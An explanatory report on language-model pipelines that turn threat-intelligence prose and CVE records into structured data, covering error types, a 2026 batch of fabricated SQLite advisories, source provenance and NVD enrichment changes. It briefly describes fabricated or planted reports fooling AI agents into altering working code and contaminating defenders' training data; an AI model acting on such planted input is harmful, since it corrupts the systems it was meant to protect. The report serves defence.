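# Reliability of threat intelligence structured by language models for automated defence

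## What the pipeline does, from vulnerability report to defensive action

Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) is evidence about attackers, their methods and the vulnerabilities they use, which organisations gather to guide their defence. Much of it arrives as prose, such as a security company's account of a break-in, a vendor's bulletin about a flaw in its product, or a warning from a government agency. Its readers work mainly in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems and respond to attacks. They use it to decide, for example, which server to patch first or which internet address to block.

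Scanners, ticket queues and planning programs need intelligence as a structured record, with fixed fields that software can read, because they cannot use prose. Filling in those fields by hand is slow and inconsistent, according to *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph*, a study by the security company SentinelOne, and pattern-matching software only helps with items in a rigid format, such as IP addresses and file hashes. Large language models can also fill fields that depend on understanding the text, such as whether attackers controlled a web domain or whether it came up only in a description of normal traffic. Staff are also scarce. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Atani, 2025) cites industry estimates of 1.8 to 4 million unfilled security jobs worldwide and puts labour at 80 per cent of an operations centre's budget.

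### More than 100,000 vulnerabilities in a year

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is the public entry for one known vulnerability. A CVE Numbering Authority, typically the vendor of the affected product or a research organisation, assigns it a unique identifier that combines a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2023-28901.

These authorities published 47,801 records in 2025, according to the monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, which draws on the CVE Program's own repository. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 records for 2026 by 13 November, while the tracker CVE.ICU showed 97,664 the next morning. Epoch AI's total was 109,348 by 5 December. The trackers' counts differ by a few per cent, but all are more than double the 2025 total. In June, the international security organisation FIRST had forecast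 66,000 for the whole year, according to *Antallet kjente sårbarheter har eksplodert* (Jørgenrud, 2026).

In November, 17,223 records arrived, or about 574 a day. An analyst who spent five minutes on each would need 48 hours to get through one day's records. Sorting by severity does not reduce the workload enough, since 46 per cent of November's records were rated high or critical.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI tools. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, adds other causes, including numbering authorities clearing their backlogs and more advisories from the code-hosting site GitHub. It also cautions that more vulnerabilities do not necessarily mean more risk. The exploitation figures partly support this, because attackers use few of the vulnerabilities, but the number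 they use is rising. VulnCheck puts the share exploited at a steady 1.4 per cent, which for 2026 came to 1,363 by mid-November. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports a far lower count from that company's threat researchers, who found 141 vulnerabilities both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of the year, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

Attackers have also become quicker. According to VulnCheck figures cited by Cornelißen, the median time from a CVE's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Security teams therefore have to find one or two records in every hundred, among twice as many records and in a third less time. This workload explains why teams use language models to read the records. Bressers says, "We don't have a security problem anymore. We have a data problem now," but that overstates the change, since somebody still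 has to install the patches.

### The catalogues behind a record

A CVE record can contain little more than a number and a paragraph of description. Other public systems provide standard terms for further details. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness, such as improper access control or buffer overflow. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) uses factors such as the complexity of the attack and the privileges it requires to calculate a severity score from 0 to 10. A score of 7.0 or above is high, and 9.0 or above is critical.

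The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, collects CVE records, and its analysts add severity, weakness and product data to them. This step, called enrichment, takes judgement. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 07/08/2026* (2026) compares the analysts' ratings with those of VulDB, which issued the records. For CVE-2026-8112, VulDB rated the possible damage to confidentiality and integrity as low, but the NIST analysts rated both as high because the entry listed nothing to limit the damage. NIST has since cut back its enrichment, so users of the records now have to make more of these judgements themselves.

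A severity score measures how bad an attack would be, not whether anyone is carrying one out. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists vulnerabilities it has confirmed as exploited in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA set up the catalogue in 2021 and set deadlines by which federal agencies had to patch the listed flaws, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports.

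ATT&CK is a catalogue of attacker behaviour that the non-profit organisation MITRE maintains. It covers how attackers get into a system and what they do once inside. Each technique is a numbered entry. For example, T1190 is exploiting an application that faces the internet, and T1059 is running commands through a script interpreter. The catalogue holds roughly 900 techniques, according to *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (Huff, Dale and colleagues, 2026), so anyone who labels a sentence from a report has many similar entries to choose from.

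STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard machine-readable format for combining these pieces of threat intelligence. A STIX file contains objects, such as a vulnerability or an attacker, and relationships that link them. *Evaluating Open-Weight LLMs for Generating Structured Threat Information for Autonomous Vehicle Vulnerabilities* (Erfan, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) gives the real example of CVE-2023-28901, a flaw in the car maker Skoda's cloud that let remote attackers obtain customers' data by supplying an arbitrary vehicle identification number. In STIX, the short text description of this flaw becomes separate objects for the vendor, the cloud infrastructure, the affected service, the vulnerability, the attack pattern and the attacker. Relationships record that the vulnerability affects the service and that the attacker exploits the vulnerability. The record also includes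 two labels, CWE-200 for exposure of sensitive information and T1190 for how the attacker gets in.

### An invented report

Real reports run to many pages. The one below is invented, down to its CVE labels, and is short enough to keep in mind.

> *(Invented report, March 2026)* Attackers broke into a logistics company by exploiting CVE-A, a flaw in its internet-facing file-transfer server. They then ran PowerShell scripts to collect customer files. The same group used CVE-B, a flaw in a VPN gateway, against other companies in 2023. The server's vendor has fixed CVE-A in version 4.2, and its bulletin also announces a patch for CVE-C.

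A VPN gateway is the device that connects remote staff to a company's network. Of the three vulnerabilities, only CVE-A played a part in this break-in. CVE-B is part of the group's history, and CVE-C is merely listed in the same bulletin as CVE-A. A person sees these differences at once, but software that collects CVE numbers does not distinguish between the three.

### From text to record

The pipeline has six stages: retrieve, extract, label, check, store and act.

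The pipeline retrieves the report, the vendor's bulletin, the CVE records and the current KEV catalogue. Fetching documents when a question is asked and giving them to the model with the question is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A model that answers from its training alone has no information about a CVE record that appeared yesterday, but it may still produce a plausible answer. The fetched pages then need cleaning. SentinelOne's researchers remove menus, footers and scripts and pass on plain text, which also removes any command or file name that the report shows only in a screenshot.

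In the extraction stage, the model receives the text with a list of fields and rules for filling them, and returns a record, usually in JSON format. From the invented report, it should extract the three CVE numbers, the affected products, the dates, the fixed version and each vulnerability's role in the incident. The rules must also cover information missing from the report. SentinelOne lets the model enter "None" where a report lacks evidence, and instructs it not to treat missing evidence for one answer as evidence for another.

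Labelling adds catalogue terms that the report may not contain. The invented report contains neither T1190 nor T1059. The model has to infer the first from "exploiting a flaw in its internet-facing server" and the second from "ran PowerShell scripts". It may also have to assign a CWE entry or judge whether attackers are exploiting a flaw. These are interpretations, so searching the source text for a label cannot show whether it is right.

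A correct record for the invented report, much simplified, could look like this:

```json
{
  "objects": [
    {"id": "group-1", "type": "intrusion-set", "name": "unnamed group"},
    {"id": "vuln-1", "type": "vulnerability", "name": "CVE-A",
     "product": "file-transfer server", "fixed_in": "4.2",
     "role": "exploited in this incident",
     "evidence": "exploiting CVE-A, a flaw in its internet-facing file-transfer server"},
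    {"id": "vuln-2", "type": "vulnerability", "name": "CVE-B",
     "product": "VPN gateway", "role": "background, 2023"},
    {"id": "vuln-3", "type": "vulnerability", "name": "CVE-C",
     "role": "background, same bulletin"},
    {"id": "tech-1", "type": "attack-pattern", "technique": "T1190"},
    {"id": "tech-2", "type": "attack-pattern", "technique": "T1059"}
  ],
  "relationships": [
    {"source": "group-1", "type": "exploits", "target": "vuln-1"},
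    {"source": "group-1", "type": "uses", "target": "tech-1"},
    {"source": "group-1", "type": "uses", "target": "tech-2"}
  ],
  "source_date": "2026-03"
}
```

Real STIX has timestamps, longer identifiers and a fixed list of relationship types. The role and evidence fields are the kind of addition a team makes for its own purposes. Some teams drop the standard altogether. SentinelOne, for example, uses in-house formats that match its own log data, but recommends STIX for organisations that exchange intelligence with others.

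After the checks, the record is stored, often in a threat intelligence platform. Thousands of organisations use MISP, an open-source example, according to Habibzadeh and colleagues. Storage lets many programs use the record, but it also keeps the record in circulation after the facts have changed. In the last stage, a person or a program acts on the record. Response software can run predefined sequences of steps, called playbooks, without waiting for a person.

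### Telling whether a record is right

Where experts have already worked out the correct answer for a report, three measures describe how close a model came. Precision is the share of extracted items that are right. Recall is the share of right items that the model extracted. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either of them is low. Suppose the task is to list the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in the invented incident. The correct list contains CVE-A and nothing else. A model that returns all three numbers has a recall of 1, because it missed nothing, and a precision of 1/3, so that

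F1 = 2 × (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5.

In daily operation, the correct answers are not known in advance, so a pipeline has to rely on indirect signs of accuracy. One is the model's stated confidence, which helps only if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. For example, about nine in ten of the items marked as 90 per cent certain should be correct. Another is self-consistency frequency, the share of repeated runs in which the model gives the same item. If ten runs on the invented report list CVE-A as exploited ten times and CVE-B four times, the frequencies are 1.0 and 0.4, and CVE-B should be checked again. However, a model that misreads a sentence the same way every time will reach 1.0 on a wrong item.

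A gate is a rule that determines from such signs whether a record goes into use automatically, goes to a person or stays on hold. A simple gate might admit a record only if every CVE number in it occurs in the source and every item has a frequency of at least 0.9.

### Four ways for the record to be wrong

- Fabrication is model output that nothing in the source supports (many papers call it hallucination), such as an entry for "CVE-D", a number that occurs in neither the report nor the bulletin.
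- An outdated fact was true when its source appeared: if the vendor withdraws version 4.2 a week later and releases 4.3, a record that still gives 4.2 as the fix is out of date.
- A background mention is an item that a report does name but that played no part in the incident it describes, and the error lies in recording CVE-B or CVE-C as exploited in the break-in.
- A wrong technique label attaches the wrong ATT&CK entry to behaviour that the report does describe, for instance T1133, which covers entry through remote-access services such as VPNs, to the attack on the file-transfer server.

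No single check catches all of these errors. Searching the report for each CVE number catches CVE-D but not CVE-B or CVE-C, because those two do appear in the report. Version 4.2 also passes, and the problem can be found only by checking a newer bulletin. Catching the wrong label requires a person or tool that can distinguish T1133 from T1190.

### What an error costs

The harm a mistake does depends on where the record goes. The mildest case is a ticket for an analyst. Operations centres usually have junior analysts sort incoming alerts and escalate the serious ones. If a ticket wrongly lists CVE-B as part of the March break-in, the analyst opens the report, sees the year 2023 and closes the ticket, which takes a few minutes. An omission is worse here than a false entry, because without a ticket nobody has a reason to check the report.

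Agencies have less room to reconsider when they are ordered to patch. In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires federal agencies to prioritise patches by four criteria: whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether the vulnerability is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives them. These criteria determine whether the deadline is three days, 14 days, 60 days or the next system upgrade (陳, 2026, *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*). The three-day deadline, which includes weekends, applies to an exposed system with a known exploited vulnerability if the attack can be automated or gives the attacker full control. In the worst cases, the agency must also investigate whether someone has already broken in.

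Suppose a company outside government copies this scheme but, instead of looking up the KEV catalogue, lets a model infer from reports which vulnerabilities attackers exploit. A record that wrongly marks CVE-C as exploited could trigger an emergency patch and a forensic search over a flaw that nobody has attacked. Failing to mark CVE-A as exploited would leave it unpatched for weeks. The company has no reason to run this risk for KEV status, which it can look up in the catalogue. An error in a single true-or-false field could also lead to the wrong blocking measure. If a domain belongs to the attackers, a firewall can block it outright, but if they hijacked a legitimate site, SentinelOne advises narrower, reversible measures such as filtering single addresses.

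Errors are hardest to see when the record is used to plan defences. It might feed the planner of Huff and colleagues, which simulates attackers and picks protective measures within a budget, or the attack paths that *CVE2AP* (2026) generates for planning programs. If the record lists CVE-B as a current method, a planner could put next month's money into VPN gateways while the group is breaking into file-transfer servers. The plan would look reasonable, and the person approving it would see a list of measures and costs rather than the sentence about 2023.

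## Choosing sources and screening out fabricated records

A language model can copy every fact from a report correctly and still produce a false record if the report is wrong. Precision and recall don't detect this error because they compare the record only with the report, not with the software or attack it describes. In July 2026, a batch of invented vulnerabilities reached the public databases that many pipelines use.

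### Fifty-four invented vulnerabilities

A batch of 55 advisories, notices in which researchers and vendors describe a flaw, came from a newly created GitHub repository. They concerned three open-source projects, which were the database engine SQLite, used in most phones and browsers, the image library libraw and the audio library ESP32-audioI2S. According to Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, some of the advisories became published CVE records that same week.

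Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, examined six of the SQLite entries for the software security company JFrog. Each described a use-after-free error, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. The NVD listed three as critical and three as high. Berger downloaded the SQLite versions named in the advisories and looked for the code they described.

| Record | Score | What the advisory claimed | What JFrog found |
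|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | An error in a named function of version 3.41 | SQLite's developers added that function only in mid-2025 |
| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | A fix in version 3.51.3 | The source file is identical in 3.51.2 and 3.51.3 |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | An error at two numbered lines | One line is a comment, the other an unrelated memory request |
| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | An error involving a named function | Version 3.41 has no such function |
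| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | An error at lines 3555 and 3575 | The file has 2,706 lines |
| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | An error after a call with one argument | The real function takes two, and the code clears the pointer straight afterwards |

Berger also compiled the official releases and ran the sample attack from each advisory under a tool that detects memory errors. Three samples ran as ordinary queries, and SQLite rejected the other three as malformed. None of the six advisories appeared on SQLite's own list of vulnerabilities. In a wider audit of all 55 advisories, JFrog judged 54 to be entirely made up. The other described a real bug, but nobody had verified the details.

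The text detector GPTZero classed the advisories as AI-generated. This is weak evidence that any single entry is fabricated, because according to Berger the result applied to the whole repository, including the advisory with the real bug. People also use AI tools to find many real flaws and then to write the advisories. The missing functions and lines are much stronger evidence of fabrication.

The fabricated entries got through because nobody had to reproduce the flaw at any stage. Anyone can describe a vulnerability and propose a severity score through MITRE's public form, which does not verify the sender's identity. NVD analysts used to examine incoming entries in depth, but according to Berger this ended in February 2024, when a surge of reports overwhelmed NIST. A severity score is not evidence that a flaw exists, since an analyst can follow the CVSS rules correctly and give an invented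 memory error a 9.8. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, first gave the nonexistent flaw CVE-2026-51302 the maximum score of 10.0, and a day later had lowered it to 7.6, which is still a high rating.

A model that returned "SQLite 3.41, use-after-free, 9.8" from the first advisory would have extracted its contents correctly. Looking up the CVE number would not have exposed the problem, because the number was real and that check only catches numbers the extracting model invents. Berger warns that an AI agent working from such a record could search for the missing function, write a patch for it and alter working code. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, also considers AI agents the most likely to be fooled. The risk is plausible, but Berger gives no example of an agent that acted on one of these records.

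MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July, the day after the date on Berger's report. If so, the one real bug lost its number along with the fabricated ones.

### What a CVE number certifies

runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* counts nearly 500 organisations that can issue CVE numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, determine which of them handles a given flaw. The authority whose scope best fits the product, often the vendor, gets the first chance. If the flaw is already public and that authority declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root decides whether a vulnerability exists. The Root then has another 72 hours to have a different authority assign the number. This may be an authority of last resort, a role that MITRE also fills. Last-resort authorities receive many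 requests, and the rules let them limit their effort, for example by not notifying the vendor.

Before assigning a CVE number, an authority should have "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability, and it judges for itself what is reasonable. It must name at least one product that is or may be affected, and normally the type or cause of the flaw. It does not have to reproduce the flaw. If it still cannot decide after a good-faith effort, it should "err on the side of assignment", so that people have a common name for the problem while they discuss it. A CVE number therefore means that an authority found someone's claim credible enough to name.

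How thoroughly a report was checked before it received a number depends on who issued the number. A vendor can test a report against its own code. Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, writes that most authorities that assign numbers for other people's software work on an honour system, because they lack the money, the software or the technical details to verify what they receive. A pipeline can read the issuing authority from the record and treat numbers that vendors assign to their own software differently from those assigned to other people's.

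Stricter checks at this point would delay the naming of real flaws. They would also require more checking, which is already scarce. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team of the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that anyone can now produce candidate flaws with a language model, and that the bottleneck is finding out which are real. In Valsorda's experience, a project's security inbox contains about as much noise as a model's raw output.

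After publication, an authority can mark a doubtful record by rejecting it or by tagging it "disputed", and software can easily confuse the two. Rejected is one of three states a record can be in, along with reserved and published. Reserved means that an authority has set the number aside without publishing details, and NIST leaves such records out of the NVD. "Disputed" is a tag on a published record, and it can be temporary or stay indefinitely, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags*. An earlier version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* allowed a last-resort authority to publish a record with the tag already attached if the evidence did not prove that a vulnerability existed.

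Members of the CVE Program must display the "disputed" tag with an explanation. Companies are not required to do this in their own pipelines, and if a pipeline's record format has no field for the tag, a disputed flaw looks the same as any other.

Authorities reject records for several reasons. They may have found that no vulnerability exists, or they may have issued two numbers for one flaw and withdrawn the spare. In the second case, the flaw is real and needs a patch under its other number. The authority must give a reason for the rejection, so the pipeline should store it. According to the manual page for Debian's *cve-reject*, rejecting a published record removes both the issuer's official data and whatever other organisations added. A copy that a pipeline made earlier keeps its product name and its severity score of 9.8 until the pipeline deletes or marks them.

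### Gold Eagle

On 14 July 2026, two weeks before the SQLite affair, the White House launched a vulnerability clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. It is meant to gather findings from government and industry, identify the critical ones and coordinate repairs, with the help of AI. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) lists CISA, the Treasury and Defense departments, critical infrastructure operators and unnamed open-source organisations as participants. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit in with CISA's existing programmes.

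Most of the doubts are about whether flaws will get fixed. Gold Eagle has a coordinating role and cannot order a company to fix anything. *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that analysts were asking whether the programme could get flaws fixed at all, rather than whether it could find more. The experts in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown, but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

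Gathering and ranking reports does not establish that they are true. If the Gold Eagle clearinghouse accepted an invented advisory, the advisory would come out with a government label. A team choosing sources is therefore wise to treat a Gold Eagle entry as a pointer to the original finding, and as confirmation only if somebody in the programme has tested the flaw.

### Several reports, one origin

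The NVD, CISA and Red Hat all gave severe ratings to fabricated SQLite flaws. All three relied on the same GitHub repository, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

Suppose one report in ten makes a false claim. Two independent reports will both be false about one time in a hundred. If the second copies the first, the chance that both are false stays at one in ten, and more copies don't lower it.

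In *The CTI Echo Chamber*, Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026) measured how much published threat intelligence reports have in common. They collected 13,308 files covering two decades from ten public collections, and used OpenAI's o3 model to extract the attackers, victims, motives, techniques and technical traces such as file hashes. Two experts checked the output for 100 reports and found an F1 of 0.94. The dataset holds 12,723 records from 1,626 publishers, mainly security companies but also government agencies and news sites.

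Even this curated material contained duplicates. The researchers first removed files with identical hashes, but the same web page saved with a different footer or layout has a different hash. They then grouped files by title, year and publisher, which flagged 1,185 files, and removed 547 of them as duplicates. They kept the rest because these were, for example, instalments or updates of an earlier report. Neither method would catch a news article that retells a company's report under its own headline.

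The researchers compared publishers using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two publishers share divided by the number that either of them has. The average was 1.3 per cent across all publishers and 23.4 per cent among the 30 largest. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites an earlier study by Bouwman and colleagues that found between 2.5 and 4.0 per cent. Most publishers therefore report different things rather than repeating one another. For the hundred best-documented groups of attackers, a single publisher typically supplied less than 30 per cent of the known details.

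A few pairs of publishers overlapped by more than 75 per cent. Suarez-Roman and colleagues suspect that these publishers see the same attacks, which would make their agreement valuable, but the index cannot distinguish this from copying. The low averages are also uncertain, because publishers give the same attackers different names and the researchers could match only some of them.

Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, directly traced how security vendors share material with one another. They wrote harmless programs that behaved suspiciously and submitted them to 30 vendors. When run, each program contacted a web address that encoded where it had run before, so they could trace it from one company to the next. Only 17 per cent of the vendors passed on what they had found, and four central ones redistributed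 most of the material to everyone else. They warn that such resharing "can create the illusion of consensus".

On average, 27.5 vendors judged the harmless file malicious. This number does not measure copying, since many of them may have scanned the file themselves and reacted to the same bait. In another experiment, the researchers wrapped WinRAR, an ordinary program for compressing files, in a packer, a tool that compresses and encrypts other software. Between 31 and 40 of 72 detection engines flagged the result. Engines can make the same mistake without copying one another, because many of them treat packed files as suspicious. Independent confirmation therefore requires a different method of observation as well as a different company.

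### Planted intelligence

Berger does not establish who invented the SQLite flaws or why. Other false reports may be deliberate. An attacker can publish a convincing report of a nonexistent threat to keep analysts busy, draw attention away from a real operation or contaminate the data defenders use to train their own systems. Researchers showed that fake reports generated with GPT-2, a model from 2019, could convince experienced security professionals. Current models write far better and cost little to run.

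*An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Janku, Xiao and Caris, 2025) presents VeraCTI, a detector for such reports built on the principle that "all information is false until proven". VeraCTI checks the reputation of the web page and extracts up to ten key statements. It then searches the web for articles that support or contradict them, and looks up any addresses and file hashes in databases such as VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many antivirus products. A language model uses the results to estimate the probability that the report is misleading.

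VeraCTI reached an F1 of 0.88 on 150 reports, some authentic, some machine-written and some a mixture. It did best on complete fabrications and only moderately well on authentic reports with altered passages. That weakness matters because a forger can misdirect a defence by changing the product name or the address to block in a true report, and every other detail will still prove correct when checked.

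The method also has trouble with new reports. VeraCTI flags addresses that outside databases do not recognise, but the first true report of an attack contains addresses that nobody has listed. Conversely, a false claim gains support once others have copied it. On 30 July, for example, a search for the SQLite entries would have found them in the NVD. A detector of this kind can help decide which reports a person reads first, but someone still needs to find out where a claim came from, even when its suspicion score is low.

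### A procedure for sources

The first step is to rank sources by type, separately for each kind of claim, because no source is best for everything.

| Claim | Strongest source | Weaker sources |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw exists, and a certain version fixes it | The vendor's bulletin or the project's own code | A CVE record from another authority, an outside researcher's advisory |
| Attackers are exploiting the flaw somewhere | The KEV catalogue | A security company's report, press coverage |
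| The flaw played a part in a particular break-in | The report of whoever investigated it | News articles, feeds that combine other feeds |

If the team drops lower-ranked sources, it loses coverage. The ten largest publishers in the collection of Suarez-Roman and colleagues accounted for only 30.7 per cent of the named attackers, and the largest 50 for less than 75 per cent. Dropping these sources can also cause delays. Where a vendor does not respond, a public flaw may wait about six days for its CVE number under the two 72-hour limits, so a pipeline that accepts only numbered flaws starts that much later. Vendors may also be slow to admit a flaw, and until they do, a true report looks much like an invented one. The team should therefore run more checks on low-ranked reports rather than exclude them.

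Next, the pipeline follows the claim's links and citations back to someone who describes their own observation, such as a log entry, a malware sample or a test. If two news sites and a newsletter cover the invented March break-in and all link to the security company's account, the team has one source for the role of CVE-A and three copies of it. For a flaw in open-source software, the pipeline also checks the code. A program can check in seconds whether the named function exists in the named version and whether the file is long enough to have a line 3555. Berger also lists a missing link to the developers' fix and an empty product field as warning signs, though they also occur in careless records of real flaws.

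Some claims cannot be traced to their origin. Commercial feeds often omit their sources, and Galloway and colleagues found that the link between a malicious file and the files it installs is often lost as vendors pass material on. There are too many records for people to trace every claim by hand, but they can trace those in records that concern software the organisation runs and would trigger an action.

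The third step, independent confirmation, also applies to each claim separately. For CVE-A, the vendor's bulletin confirms the flaw and the fix, but only somebody with access to the logistics company's systems can confirm that attackers used the flaw there. The most direct way to confirm that a flaw exists is to run the sample attack in an isolated environment, as Berger advises. A successful attack confirms the flaw, but a failed one does not rule it out because the sample may be faulty, which is why JFrog also read the source code.

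Confirmation is the most demanding step. Publishers overlap so little that most details in threat reports have no second source, and a pipeline that required one would discard most of what it collected. Waiting for confirmation also takes time. In experiments by Galloway and colleagues, one antivirus company took about two days to pass material on, which would use up most of the three days that CISA allows federal agencies for the most urgent patches. Confirmation is worth requiring where acting on a false claim would do damage, such as blocking a business partner's domain, but a vendor's bulletin about its own product is enough to schedule a routine update.

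Finally, the pipeline records the provenance of each claim, meaning where it came from and what supports it. For the role of CVE-A, the entry could look like this:

```json
{
  "claim": "CVE-A exploited in this incident",
  "origin": "security company's incident report",
  "origin_date": "2026-03",
  "basis": "investigator's own analysis",
  "copies": ["news site 1", "news site 2", "newsletter"],
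  "independent_confirmation": [],
  "cve_state": "published",
  "cve_tags": []
}
```

The copies stay in the record so that nobody later mistakes them for confirmation. The origin must be a document the model was given, because models sometimes add facts from outside it. Suarez-Roman and colleagues found that o3 added correct details that the report did not contain, and they counted these as errors.

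Recording provenance doesn't reduce coverage and adds hardly any delay, but someone has to maintain the fields, and feeds that don't name their sources will leave gaps in them. Provenance helps when a source turns out to be bad. For example, a team that had stored the GitHub repository as the origin of its SQLite records could have found them all with one search on 30 July, a day before MITRE's rejection, and cancelled the tickets.

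## Keeping retrieved intelligence current and resolving conflicts

Even a claim from the best source can be false by the time somebody acts on it. In the invented case, anyone who follows the vendor's original bulletin on CVE-A after version 4.3 has replaced 4.2 will install a withdrawn patch.

*Evaluating Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Ali, Hwang and Lin, 2025) measures freshness by how recently a platform updated its information. But age alone is a poor guide. A two-year-old account of CVE-A's role in the March break-in can still be correct because that role will not change, while a list of exploited vulnerabilities can be out of date after a day.

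### Five ways a record goes out of date

| What is out of date | Example | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The model gives 4.1 as the server's newest version, which was true when its training ended | The value appears in none of the retrieved documents |
| The copy in the retrieval index | The vendor edits its bulletin on Tuesday, but the pipeline last fetched the page on Monday | The stored text differs from the live page |
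| The source | The security company never edits its March report, which still recommends 4.2 | The stored and live texts match, but the vendor's newer bulletin disagrees |
| The fact | Attackers begin to exploit CVE-C in May | The KEV catalogue gains an entry dated after the record |
| The label catalogue | MITRE replaces a technique number | The number carries a revocation mark or is missing from the current list |

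A wrong value in a record can have several causes. If a record wrongly gives 4.2, the first step is to look for that number in the stored copy of the source. If it isn't there, the model supplied it. If it is in the stored copy but not on the live page, the index is old. If it is also on the live page, either the source is out of date or the fact has only just changed, and only another source can show which.

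Fetching pages more often only fixes an out-of-date index. It can't correct a report that its publisher never edits, or stop a fact from changing after the pipeline has stored it. In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) give the example of Zerologon (CVE-2020-1472), a flaw in the way Windows networks handle logins. Few attackers used it at first, and many datasets treated it as low risk, but over the following months it became a common tool in ransomware attacks. The early assessments reflected what people knew at the time, so a pipeline could have avoided the error only by reassessing the flaw later.

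### What NIST stopped doing in April 2026

The NVD aimed to enrich every CVE record until 15 April 2026, when NIST (2026) ended the policy. Many pipelines still depend on the enriched records. Submissions had grown by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and analysts could not keep up, even though they enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year. That is about 115 records a day, a fifth of the roughly 574 that arrived each day in November 2026.

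NIST's analysts now prioritise three groups of vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026): those in the KEV catalogue, those in software that the US federal government uses, and those in critical software as defined by a 2021 executive order. Other records still enter the NVD, with the status "Not Scheduled". NIST also gave this status to its backlog of all unenriched records that the NVD had published before 1 March 2026. The backlog contained no KEV entries, because the analysts had always handled those first.

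"Not Scheduled" means that NIST has no current plan to enrich the record. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Status*, the flaw may fall outside the database's scope, or NIST may lack the resources to deal with it. The label does not mean that the flaw is minor. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact vulnerabilities, and users can request enrichment by email.

The NVD's API uses different status names from its website. It returns "Deferred" for "Not Scheduled" and "Modified" for "Modified After Enrichment", so a program that searches it for "Not Scheduled" finds nothing. The meaning of "Deferred" has also changed. In April, NIST moved every record that it had marked as deferred in 2025 to "Modified After Enrichment". A pipeline that compares a "Deferred" status saved last year with one fetched today may therefore treat two different meanings as the same.

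NIST also used to reanalyse an enriched record whenever it changed. It now does so only if it knows of a change that materially affects the enrichment. As a result, a record can combine a description from August with a severity score from February, even in a copy fetched a minute ago. The database publishes a changelog for every CVE, according to NVD's *CVE FAQs*, and programs can read it through the Change History API. A pipeline can use the changelog to check whether the description changed after the analysts set the score.

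Fewer records will also have a second severity score. NIST no longer routinely adds its own score when the issuing authority has supplied one, though Infosecurity Magazine reports that NIST analysts may still step in if they think the authority's score doesn't fit the flaw. If the authority supplied none, a record outside the priority groups may have no score.

Software that expects a score can mishandle a missing one without reporting an error. If a rule says to open an urgent ticket when the score is 7.0 or higher, an empty value fails the comparison in many programs, so no ticket opens. Other programs replace the empty value with zero, which puts the flaw at the bottom of the queue. A missing product list can do more damage. Enrichment adds standard product identifiers, which a scanner can match against a company's inventory. If the list is empty, the scanner finds no affected machines,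 and the administrator sees the same clean result as for a flaw in software the company doesn't own.

A safer pipeline stores "unknown" as a separate value from "low" and "not affected". It uses the issuer's score where there is one, records who set it, and looks for the product name in the description and the vendor's bulletin. If a language model estimates the missing score, the record has to mark it as an estimate, or later users will mistake it for NIST's score.

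NIST is considering more automation. Poireault (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* that NIST published a request for information on 12 August 2026, with 30 questions about how the NVD should change and use AI. New CVE records already enter the database automatically within about an hour, so the delay comes from the analysts' work. NIST wants vulnerability management to become "continuous, contextual, and automated". Comments closed on 13 October. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* with four structural changes for rebuilding the wider CVE system. The request does not commit NIST to any change, so a team building a pipeline now should plan for the April rules.

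### When a technique changes its number

ATT&CK changes on a more regular schedule, with MITRE publishing a major version roughly every April and October. MITRE released the current version, v20, on 13 October 2026 (*Updates*, October 2026) and has since corrected its data in v20.1. The part that covers company networks has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, up from 222 and 475 in April.

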